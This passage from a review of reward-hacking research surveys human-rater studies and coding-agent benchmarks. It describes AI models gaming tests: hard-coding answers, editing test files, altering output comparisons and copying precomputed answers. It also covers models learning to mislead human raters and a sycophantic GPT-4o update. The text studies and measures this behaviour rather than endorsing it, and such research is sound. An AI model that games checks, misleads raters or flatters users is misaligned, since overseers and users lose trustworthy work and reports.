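The paper describes the exploitation rate as a lower bound on wrong credits because it counts a credit as wrong only when all three judges reject the criterion. This holds only if those unanimous rejections are right. Against the experts' labels, unanimous rejection scored 80.5 on medical questions and 80.3 on science, while GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1. These scores give little reason to trust the panel over that judge when the two disagree. The 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may therefore include many that the training judge got right. The case against the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, is sounder because it scored 76.3 and 74.5.

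A rubric is another source of shared error, because every judge that uses it inherits its omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the policy trained on medical questions using the strong judge against the model it started from. With the rubric, the panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

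In that run, the proxy and gold scores had tracked each other closely, so the gap between them had given almost no sign of trouble. The rubrics were probably the cause, because about 90% of their weight went to criteria that a response meets by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. A policy could score well by writing more, and its medical answers grew to 2.8 times their original length.

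The verdict without a rubric also depends on the instructions given to the judges. The prompt told them to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes. It also listed conciseness among the five qualities to score. Different instructions might have made the reversal smaller, and comparing models cannot settle which instructions best match what patients or doctors would want.

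## Studies that use human judgement as the standard

Researchers usually treat human judgement as the final check on a reward model, because people don't share all the errors of a gold model. But the reward model learned from people's choices, so a policy that exploits the reward model's errors may also exploit errors in human judgement. Asking people which output they prefer shows whether the reward model still predicts their choices, but checking whether those choices are right requires tasks with independently known answers.

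### Preference for summaries as optimisation increases

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies against an early version of their final reward model. They varied the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further than others from the starting model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts.

Labellers judged that light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, they preferred the policy's summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues later measured with a synthetic gold model therefore also occurs with human judges.

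The decline came from optimising the policy unusually strongly. One over-optimised policy reached a KL divergence of 250 nats, whereas the final policies stopped at 14 and 18 nats. Labellers preferred summaries from the smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter final policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between the imitation model's summaries, but on only about 50%, no better than guessing, when the summaries came from the policy trained on human feedback. Their reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of those later comparisons. A metric's accuracy measured before training can therefore no longer hold by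 the end of training.

### Two reward models from one set of comparisons

Collecting new human judgements throughout training is slow and expensive. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used a second reward model as a cheaper check. They split their human comparisons of chatbot replies into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then optimised policies against the first model and scored the results with both. The scores agreed closely early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first. Larger reward models withstood more optimisation than smaller ones.

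The second model had no influence on the policy, so the divergence reveals errors specific to the comparisons in the first half, but not errors that a model would learn from either half. The same pool of crowdworkers supplied both halves, and Bai and colleagues mention that these workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. A reward model trained on either half could therefore learn to reward dead links.

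They therefore also asked crowdworkers to chat with saved versions of the policy and choose between the replies. They converted the choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess, in which a lead of D points predicts a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model's lead of r predicts a win rate of 1/(1 + e^(−r)). Setting the two equal gives

D = (400 / log 10) · r ≈ 174 · r

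with log the natural logarithm. This puts the proxy and the human verdict on a common scale. Suppose the reward model reports a gain of 2, which predicts 347 Elo points and a win rate of 88%. If crowdworkers choose the trained policy only 76% of the time, its real gain is 200 points, and the reward model has overstated it by 147.

The policies improved a great deal in the experiment, but their Elo scores from crowdworkers' comparisons did not match the reward models' predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to the policy producing replies unlike those in the training comparisons. High-scoring replies were also harder to rank. A reward model trained on all their data picked the crowdworkers' choice 74% of the time for replies from the original model, but 67% of the time for replies from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

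The whole error of the reward model used in training can be split into three parts:

training score − truth = (training score − second score) + (second score − raters' verdict) + (raters' verdict − truth)

Splitting the data measures the first bracket, and the Elo comparison measures the first two together. Neither measures the third, which may be large. The researchers wrote a test case in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits to not knowing, and the other gives a fluent explanation that gives the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The reward models scored the second reply much higher, and a hurried rater might also prefer it.

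### Raters who approve wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the third bracket using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. In the second, the model writes a program, which counts as correct if it passes all the unit tests for the problem (34 on average).

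They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task they used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other was a general model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checked programs with a couple of simple tests, so the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

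The raters were 35 experienced English readers and 10 engineering or computer science students. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. The readers had three minutes and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
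|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first, raters ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

The figures also allow a further inference. Add the approval rate to the error rate. A wrong output that a rater approves counts in both rates, a correct output counts in exactly one of them, and a wrong output that a rater rejects counts in neither. Hence

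approval + error = share correct + 2 × share wrong but approved

With the task-specific reward, the left-hand side rose by 21.6 points. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, wrong but approved answers rose by 10.8 points as a share of all answers. Total approval rose by only 6.0 points, so raters must have approved fewer of the correct answers. Training had made incorrect answers more persuasive and harder to tell apart from correct ones.

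The last row of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which are probably the harder ones. For the general reward, where about half of all answers were wrong, the same calculation gives a rise in false acceptance of about 17 points across all wrong answers, compared with 23.5 in the table.

Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lower effort by the raters does not explain the results. After training, the model for the reading task invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The model for the programming task wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them.

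### An objection to the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) inspected the code and found that it cut each story to about 480 tokens during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. A policy trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can earn reward only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

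Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run with the general reward model and a newer base model, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. The original study's first author defended not providing the full story, saying that human judges in earlier work had not seen all of it either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids.

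Their evidence is limited because they retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also attribute the hacking entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs makes this doubtful. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model, they no longer saw reward hacking, though accuracy stayed close to chance. They count a run as reward hacking only if the proxy rises and accuracy falls, whereas the original claim was that approval rose while accuracy stayed the same. For programming, they found a milder fault, in which training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not test how much this affected the results.

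The objection is strong against the claim that ordinary RLHF produces an effect of this size, because developers would normally give the model and its scorer access to the material in question. It is much weaker against the claim that people can be misled, because arguments optimized to score well with reward models that lacked the passage still persuaded raters who had it.

### How much of the gain is length

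Length is easier to measure than plausibility, so researchers can estimate how much of a policy's reward gain comes from writing longer responses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) grouped responses by length into 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. The average rise within groups, divided by the total rise, estimates the share of the gain that does not come from longer responses.

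| Source of the preferences | Average length in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels on answers to general questions (WebGPT) | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Upvotes on technical answers (Stack Exchange) | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| Synthetic preferences between chatbot replies | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks, because responses from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, lengths stayed closer together and the figure was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

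Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model and trained on length alone, with a reward that peaked at a target length. On WebGPT questions, the resulting policy beat the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. On the chatbot prompts, the length-only policy won 64% of the time and the reward-model policy 63%. A panel of 12 prompted OpenAI models simulated the judges, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may favour length themselves. But picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave even longer responses and won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on the chatbot prompts, so training towards a target length must have changed more than the word count.

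A reward model trained on human labels from the WebGPT comparisons learned little besides a preference for longer answers. Balancing the comparisons so that longer answers no longer won more often reduced the share of pairs that a reward model trained on them ranked correctly from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing.

A longer answer may be more informative, so a gain that comes from length may be real. In the summarisation study, which capped summaries at 48 tokens and trained its labellers, controlling for length lowered the policies' preference rates by about 5 points, but people still preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time. How much of a gain length explains depends on how much room the task leaves for padding and how carefully the raters read.

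### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, users' approval misled OpenAI about an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called *sycophancy*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before launch, the results of its standard evaluations and of an A/B test with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations tracked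 sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well.

The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on the measure that training had optimised. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the metrics it uses in such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users reward flattery, a policy trained on their ratings will do well in a test that counts those ratings. The expert testers were closer to an independent gold standard, although they gave impressions instead of scores.

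OpenAI published no figures showing how far approval and quality had diverged. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Approval now and benefit later

In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who presses thumbs-up has read the answer but hasn't yet acted on it. If the true objective is to leave users better off, even a sincere immediate rating is a proxy.

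Other recent work also shows that approval and quality can diverge. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The experiment measured misleading language, not whether anyone believed it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs.

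These studies support the finding that training on approval can raise approval without a matching gain in truth or usefulness. They do not confirm the size of the effect Wen and colleagues measured. The only direct retest of Wen and colleagues' training contradicted their result, though it used no human raters.

### Disagreement and sample size

Even unbiased raters make mistakes, and the mistakes hide small effects. In the summarisation study, two labellers agreed on 72% of comparisons. A simple model shows what this implies. Suppose each rater picks the better response with probability q and errs independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability

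a = q² + (1 − q)²

so a = 0.72 gives q = 0.83. Under this model, a researcher who is equally accurate should agree with the majority of three labellers 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%, up from 72% for a single labeller. Much of the disagreement therefore looks like noise that extra ratings would average away. The calculation can't detect a mistaken preference that labellers and researchers share, however, since it uses nothing but their agreement.

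The same model shows how many comparisons a study needs. Suppose a policy's responses are really better than its predecessor's in a share 0.5 + δ of pairs. Raters' errors shrink the visible advantage from δ to δ(2q − 1), and the formula for a rearranges to (2q − 1)² = 2a − 1. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 5% significance level then needs about

n = 1.96 / (δ² · (2a − 1))

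comparisons. For a true advantage of 5 points, that is about 800 comparisons with perfect raters and 1,800 with raters who agree 72% of the time. Bai and colleagues found only 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and at that level the study would need about 3,000. An advantage of 2 points requires about six times as many.

The human studies of reward hacking are small. With 250 questions and approval near 50%, the difference between two approval rates has a margin of error of almost 9 points if the samples are independent. The 6.0-point rise in approval for the task-specific reward is within that margin, the 9.4-point rise is just outside it, and the 14.3-point rise is well outside it. Using the same questions for both models probably narrows the margin somewhat. The evidence that raters made more errors is stronger, because Wen and colleagues compared each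 rater's error rate on the two models, which cancels out differences in leniency between raters. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting. The programming result just reached significance (p = 0.049), though, with only ten programmers.

Raters' standards can also shift during a project, and without a control, that shift can be mistaken for a change in the policy. To guard against this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the imitation model's summaries and the human-written ones in most batches and checked that the preference rate stayed steady.

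### Experts, lay raters and the case for human ratings

Collecting more ratings does not help when the raters value the wrong qualities. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarisation project in which labellers liked summaries that copied from the source. The labellers thought the finished model's output was good, but the researchers thought it was fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues achieved closer agreement between labellers and researchers by training their labellers, giving them regular feedback and dismissing the weakest.

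Experts can disagree on hard cases. Two researchers agreed on only about 65% of the most difficult comparisons, but on about 95% of those they had discussed, though discussion can also spread one person's mistake. A crowd's combined judgement can be close to that of experts. Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, presumably because training averaged out individual errors. No study described here tested whether experts resist a misleading policy better than lay raters do. Wen and colleagues used experienced raters throughout and list the comparison as future work.

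The main argument for human ratings is that there is no other standard for many qualities, such as whether a reply was kind or a summary captured the point of a post. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) goes further and treats actual user satisfaction as the true goal from which a reward model diverges. This implies that a policy succeeds if it pleases people. The GPT-4o update is a counterexample, unless "satisfaction" means what users would think later and with better information.

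The case against human ratings is strongest for quick verdicts on claims that raters can't easily check, especially when models have been trained to optimise for those verdicts. It does not extend to all human judgement, since the answer key for the reading task also came from people. They worked in panels of three to five, had the whole passage and no time limit, and were not reading arguments from a model trained to win approval.

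## Coding and agent tasks with hidden tests or planted flaws

Researchers can check a program by running it, so coding tasks let them count exploits without relying on raters' opinions. Some studies hide tests from the model, some assign tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, and others leave a known shortcut in the environment and record which models take it. These designs count different things, so their exploit rates for the same model can differ by a factor of 20 or more.

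### Visible tests and held-out tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (language models that write, run and revise code on their own) 30 large programming tasks in *SpecBench*. The reference solutions range from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent received a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. An average of 93 held-out tests checked the features in combination. In a database task, for example, visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test required both in one query. The specification already required such combinations, and the reference solution passes every test.

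The measure is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues measured this gap for OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and an open-source agent, OpenCode, running several other models. Scores on the visible tests were close to perfect in most settings, but Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. Models that did worse on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had larger gaps. Gaps also grew with task size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

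The clearest exploit came from a task to build a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. Codex wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the held-out tests. The search program that managed the drafts selected the table because it had the higher visible score. As in best-of-n, selection on the proxy was enough to favour the exploit, without any change to the model's weights.

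Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap between the two pass rates as reward hacking, even though they say this kind of failure is not deliberate.

Honest mistakes can produce the same gap. Suppose a programmer gets each feature right 95% of the time, with independent errors. If each visible test checks one feature and each held-out test needs five to work together, the program passes 95% of the visible tests but only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the held-out ones, a gap of 18 points. If each held-out test needs ten features, the gap is 35 points. Ordinary errors would produce larger gaps on larger systems and for weaker programmers, the two trends Zhao and colleagues report. Their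 results are good evidence that visible tests overstate code quality, but weak evidence about how often agents cheat.

With added visible tests that combine features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

### Signs that precede hacking

Held-out tests can also track a model during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, researchers trained seven open models on programming-contest problems with GRPO. The proxy reward came from an incomplete set of tests that a program could exploit in three known ways: interfering with the output comparison, ending the test run early or altering the test configuration. The gold reward came from a complete set of tests. The proxy pass rate rose to 86%, while the gold pass rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. The share of responses counted as hacks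 under the study's threshold rule approached 65%.

The researchers wanted to know what the models had learned before this happened. They use the name PRIME, from the paper's title, for an ability with three parts: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the proxy will accept it, and working out how to exploit the difference. They measured each part in three ways. Two judge models scored the reasoning the model wrote during training. The same judges scored the model's answers to direct questions about a fixed set of solutions. Finally, the researchers looked for patterns in the model's activations that matched those scores.

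In the direct questions, the three parts crossed a set threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25% of responses on two consecutive checks, began at about step 164. The activation patterns appeared a few steps before the corresponding answers.

This order is weaker evidence than it appears. Any training on code might improve a model's judgement of correctness, so its early improvement is unsurprising. Individual hacks also appeared well before step 164. In one published example, the model was already using an exploit at step 40 and apparently judged its solution to be correct. By step 140, it acknowledged in its reasoning that the same trick did not solve the problem but would still pass the tests.

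The forecasts are stronger evidence. The researchers calculated the share of known hacks for which a model's answers showed all three parts clearly. Checkpoints that scored high on this measure but hacked in fewer than 5% of responses reached an average hack rate of 37% twenty steps later. Those that scored low but already hacked in 15% to 30% of responses reached only 25%. The measure therefore adds information to the current hack rate. However, it requires known hacks with gold scores, and the study does not show that it would predict hacking through an exploit nobody had yet found.

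A model can also retain the ability to hack after its hack rate falls. When the researchers switched a hacking model to the gold reward, its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its PRIME score hardly changed. After 80 steps they restored the flawed reward, and the model returned to sustained hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

Removing the three activation patterns lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on a separate coding measure fell only from 61% to 59%. This suggests the patterns contribute to hacking. Removing them also made more solutions fail the proxy tests, so it did not simply turn hacks into honest solutions.

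### Tasks that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) distinguishes exploits from mistakes by using tests that cannot be passed honestly. It alters the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. One version changes the expected answer in a single test, and the other adds a test that conflicts with an existing one. Each version contains 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench Verified.

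In their main prompt, Zhong and colleagues told models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A program that passes the altered tests must violate the specification, so the pass rate serves as the exploit rate. For the repair tasks, they checked that the original correct repair failed the altered tests and discarded any task where it passed. They could not check the contest problems this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

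GPT-5, one of eight models tested, passed 76% of the repair tasks with a changed answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with a changed answer. The exploits fell into four types: editing the tests, changing how the program compares values, giving different results for identical inputs, and writing special cases for the tests. Claude models mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, used all four types.

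On contest problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5's exploit rate was 92% under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest ones. On repair tasks, stricter instructions lowered it only from 66% to 54%. When models could flag a task for human attention and stop, GPT-5's rate on repair tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought rates close to zero but somewhat reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks.

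A program that passes must violate the specification, but the model may not have meant to cheat. In one repair task, Claude Opus 4.1 justified the forbidden behaviour as compatibility with older settings. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

### Shortcuts left within reach

Most real tasks have an honest solution. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and put the tests and the script that runs them in a folder the agent could edit. They looked for exploits with held-out tests, language-model judges and a check for changes to the test files, then reviewed the flagged cases themselves. They report results separately for nine problems whose tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement.

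On the other 145 problems, the reviewers found hard-coded answers or harmful changes to the test files in one submission from Codex running GPT-5 (0.7%), three from Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4 (2.1%), and one from Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.7%). On the nine faulty problems, the agents hard-coded answers in four, three and two cases, respectively. Faulty tests therefore raised the exploit rate far more than the choice of agent did.

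The reward hacking rate also depends on whether researchers count what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, such as a program that handles small inputs properly and returns a fixed guess for large ones. Claude Code wrote heuristic solutions to 20.7% of the sound problems. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-5 as judge classified 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking, or 25.3% if heuristic solutions counted.

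Held-out tests did not fully separate heuristic programs from honest attempts. Three heuristic programs passed all of them, and four honest attempts failed one each because of a slow method or a missed edge case. Some hard-coded programs failed even the visible tests, so a study that examines only passing programs would miss them.

The GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm on the sound problems. Gabor and colleagues know of nothing it missed, but they reviewed only some of the submissions it didn't flag. Judges may do worse on larger programs. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Claude models acting as judges caught 86% to 89% of exploits on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on repair tasks.

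*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer jobs: processing data and training a small model on it, searching logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding records from scattered files. The shortcuts included a stray file with precomputed answers and a checker that verified little more than a report's format. The benchmark used fixed rules to look for signs of an exploit in the record of each run. In a manual check, 3 of 50 flagged runs were false alarms, and none of 50 unflagged runs contained an exploit. A run could give correct answers and still be an exploit, as when o3 copied the answers from the stray file.

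Exploit rates were 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning from the start. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Closing off the shortcuts reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success almost unchanged.

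Thaman's small percentages should be read with caution because they don't fit the number of observations. Each model has 60 observations per job type, from ten instances with six separately scored steps each. One exploit in 60 would be a rate of 1.7%, yet the rates listed for DeepSeek-V3 on individual job types are 0.4% to 0.8%. Even if all 35 of the model's multi-step chains were added to one job type, one exploit would still be more than 1%. The gap between models near zero and models above 10% is much larger than this discrepancy, but the order of models with rates below 1% means little.

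### A hidden score in small text worlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small environments from earlier research, into text games for language models. In five of them, the reward the agent observes differs from a hidden score for what the designers wanted. Four models each played 100 episodes per environment. The study reports average scores but no exploit rate.

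In one world, models took a short route through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on observed reward but 13.4 on the hidden score. In another world, based on a boat race, GPT-5-mini eventually stepped back and forth over one rewarded square, much like the CoastRunners boat.

The race scores show why the gap between observed reward and hidden score needs interpretation. GPT-5-mini's hidden score of 12.7 was higher than its observed reward of 9.4, so the gap did not reveal the loop. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned 24.1 points of observed reward, so the loop was a poor strategy even for earning observed reward. In a world that tests whether agents resist shutdown, the same model got an excellent hidden score, but only because it mistook the shutdown square for an item to collect.

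The prompts also never stated the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in the race rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so some of the apparent hacking occurred because the prompt had left out the goal. When they trained smaller models on the observed reward, the gap between that reward and the hidden score widened.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward-hacking rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. ITHome's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* reports the same figures, and both articles say that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top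 seven places.

If Gray Swan had run each of the 25 scenarios once, a single exploit would give a rate of 4%, so a rate of 0.8% implies that it ran the scenarios repeatedly or averaged finer scores. The press reports do not say how many runs there were, what the scenarios contained or how Gray Swan recognised an exploit. The spread between models is too wide to be chance, but it could reflect how particular models respond to these 25 scenarios. A model that always exploits one scenario and never the other 24 has a rate of 4%, so adding or removing a few scenarios could reorder the leading models. Gray Swan developed 12 other safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose own models appear on the tracker, but says that it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

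### One set of runs, several exploit rates

A percentage of exploits depends on what researchers divide by. Suppose two invented models each attempt 100 tasks:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed honestly | 40 | 12 |
| Passed through an exploit | 10 | 8 |
| Tried an exploit and failed | 20 | 4 |
| Failed honestly | 30 | 76 |
| Runs with any attempted exploit | 30% | 12% |
| Runs with a successful exploit | 10% | 8% |
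| Passing runs that used an exploit | 20% | 40% |

Model A tries exploits more often, but a passing result from model B is twice as likely to be fake. The rate per attempt describes how a model behaves when given a task. The rate among passing runs matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a program that passed its tests. It also matters during training on a pass-or-fail reward, because training reinforces the passing runs.

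Published rates also depend on which attempts are counted. In the *EvilGenie* experiment, 4.2% of Claude Code's submissions on the sound problems passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Among only the submissions that passed the visible tests, the rate is about 9%. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on one early set of tasks. He also cites a review of Claude Opus 4.8 by Cursor, a maker of coding tools, which found that 63% of successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro retrieved a known answer instead of deriving one. METR's figure includes failed exploits and Cursor's leaves out failed runs, so comparing them doesn't show whether the newer model cheats less.

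Measured exploit rates also depend on the length of a run. Thaman found that exploit rates rose with the number of linked steps in a task, but counted each chain of steps as one observation. If a model had a constant 2% chance of an exploit at every step, 4% of two-step chains and 13% of seven-step chains would contain at least one. This could explain a gradual rise, but not the sharp jump Thaman found at five steps, where models first face a check that they cannot run themselves. Zhong and colleagues likewise counted each task as one result, although they allowed up to ten submissions. Allowing up to ten submissions instead of one raised the average exploit rate on the repair tasks with conflicting tests from 33% to 38%.

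### Do more capable models hack more?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhao and colleagues find larger gaps in weaker models. Gabor and colleagues find no clear trend over time across all models, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models as they become more capable. Thaman found that o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed almost the same share of tasks (87.9% and 88.5%), but their exploit rates were 11.8% and 0%.

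Part of the conflict follows from the designs. Assume that a model considers an exploit only when it cannot solve the task honestly. Let s be its chance of solving the task honestly, t its chance of trying an exploit when it can't, and w the chance that the exploit works. Then

rate of successful exploits = (1 − s) · t · w

On an impossible task, s is zero, so the rate is t · w. Suppose a weak and a strong model are equally willing to cheat, with t = 0.5. If the weak model has s = 0.4 and w = 0.4, its rate is 12% on solvable tasks and 20% on impossible ones. If the strong model has s = 0.9 and w = 0.9, its rates are 4.5% and 45%. The strong model therefore looks safer than the weak one on solvable tasks but more dangerous on impossible ones.

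The formula is too simple for real agents, since o3 copied answers that it could have found honestly, but it helps explain two findings about difficulty that seem to conflict. When Thaman made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts unchanged, exploit rates rose for all 13 models, as the formula predicts when s is lower. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. They suggest that a model may need to understand a complicated codebase even to cheat on it, which would mean a lower w on harder tasks.

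Differences in prompts and detection methods can hide any effect of capability on reward hacking. The change in instructions that cut GPT-5's hacking rate from 92% to 1% had a larger effect than most differences between models. Held-out tests can count a weak model's honest mistakes as hacking, while counting only successful passes misses its failed exploits. A judge may also overlook a strong model's exploits if they come with a plausible explanation. These studies therefore don't establish that more capable models generally hack more, or that they hack less. A fair comparison would give models the same instructions and shortcuts, and report attempted exploits separately from successful ones. It would also include tasks that each model can solve honestly and tasks that it can't.

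### What a planted flaw leaves unknown

Benchmarks with planted flaws show what a model does when an exploit is available. They cannot measure how often ordinary training tasks contain usable flaws, which also affects how much hacking occurs in training. If a model exploits half of all flawed tasks and 2% of its training tasks are flawed, it will exploit 1% of its training tasks at first. Training then rewards those exploits, which may raise the 50% rate.

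A finished model's exploit rate also doesn't show whether flawed rewards in training caused the behaviour. The PRIME study avoids this problem by observing training, but its researchers chose an environment with three known weaknesses. Its figure of 164 steps to sustained hacking measures how fast models learned to exploit those weaknesses. A flaw that is harder to find might take far longer to exploit, or never matter.

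Researchers also already know how to recognise the flaws they plant. Thaman treats the measured rates as lower bounds because fixed rules can miss new kinds of exploit. So if the rate is low after developers close the known shortcuts, the model may have stopped cheating, or it may be using an exploit that the rules miss.

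## Reward hacking observed in frontier models

Frontier models also exploit flaws that nobody planted. Evidence from outside evaluators, companies' own training runs and records of real coding work leaves little doubt that reward hacking occurs in models built for general use. How often it occurs is much less certain, because people who report a case often cannot say how many similar runs contained no hacking.

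### Hacking despite instructions

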